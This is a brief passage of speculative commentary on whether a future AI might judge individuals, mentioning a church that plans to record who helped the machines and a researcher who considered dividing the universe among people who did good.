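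The best evidence that an AI will one day judge individuals would probably come from its designers, so anyone who wants to know could start by watching whether somebody decides to build one that does. A church has already planned to record who helped the machines, and an AI safety researcher has considered dividing the universe among people who did good.
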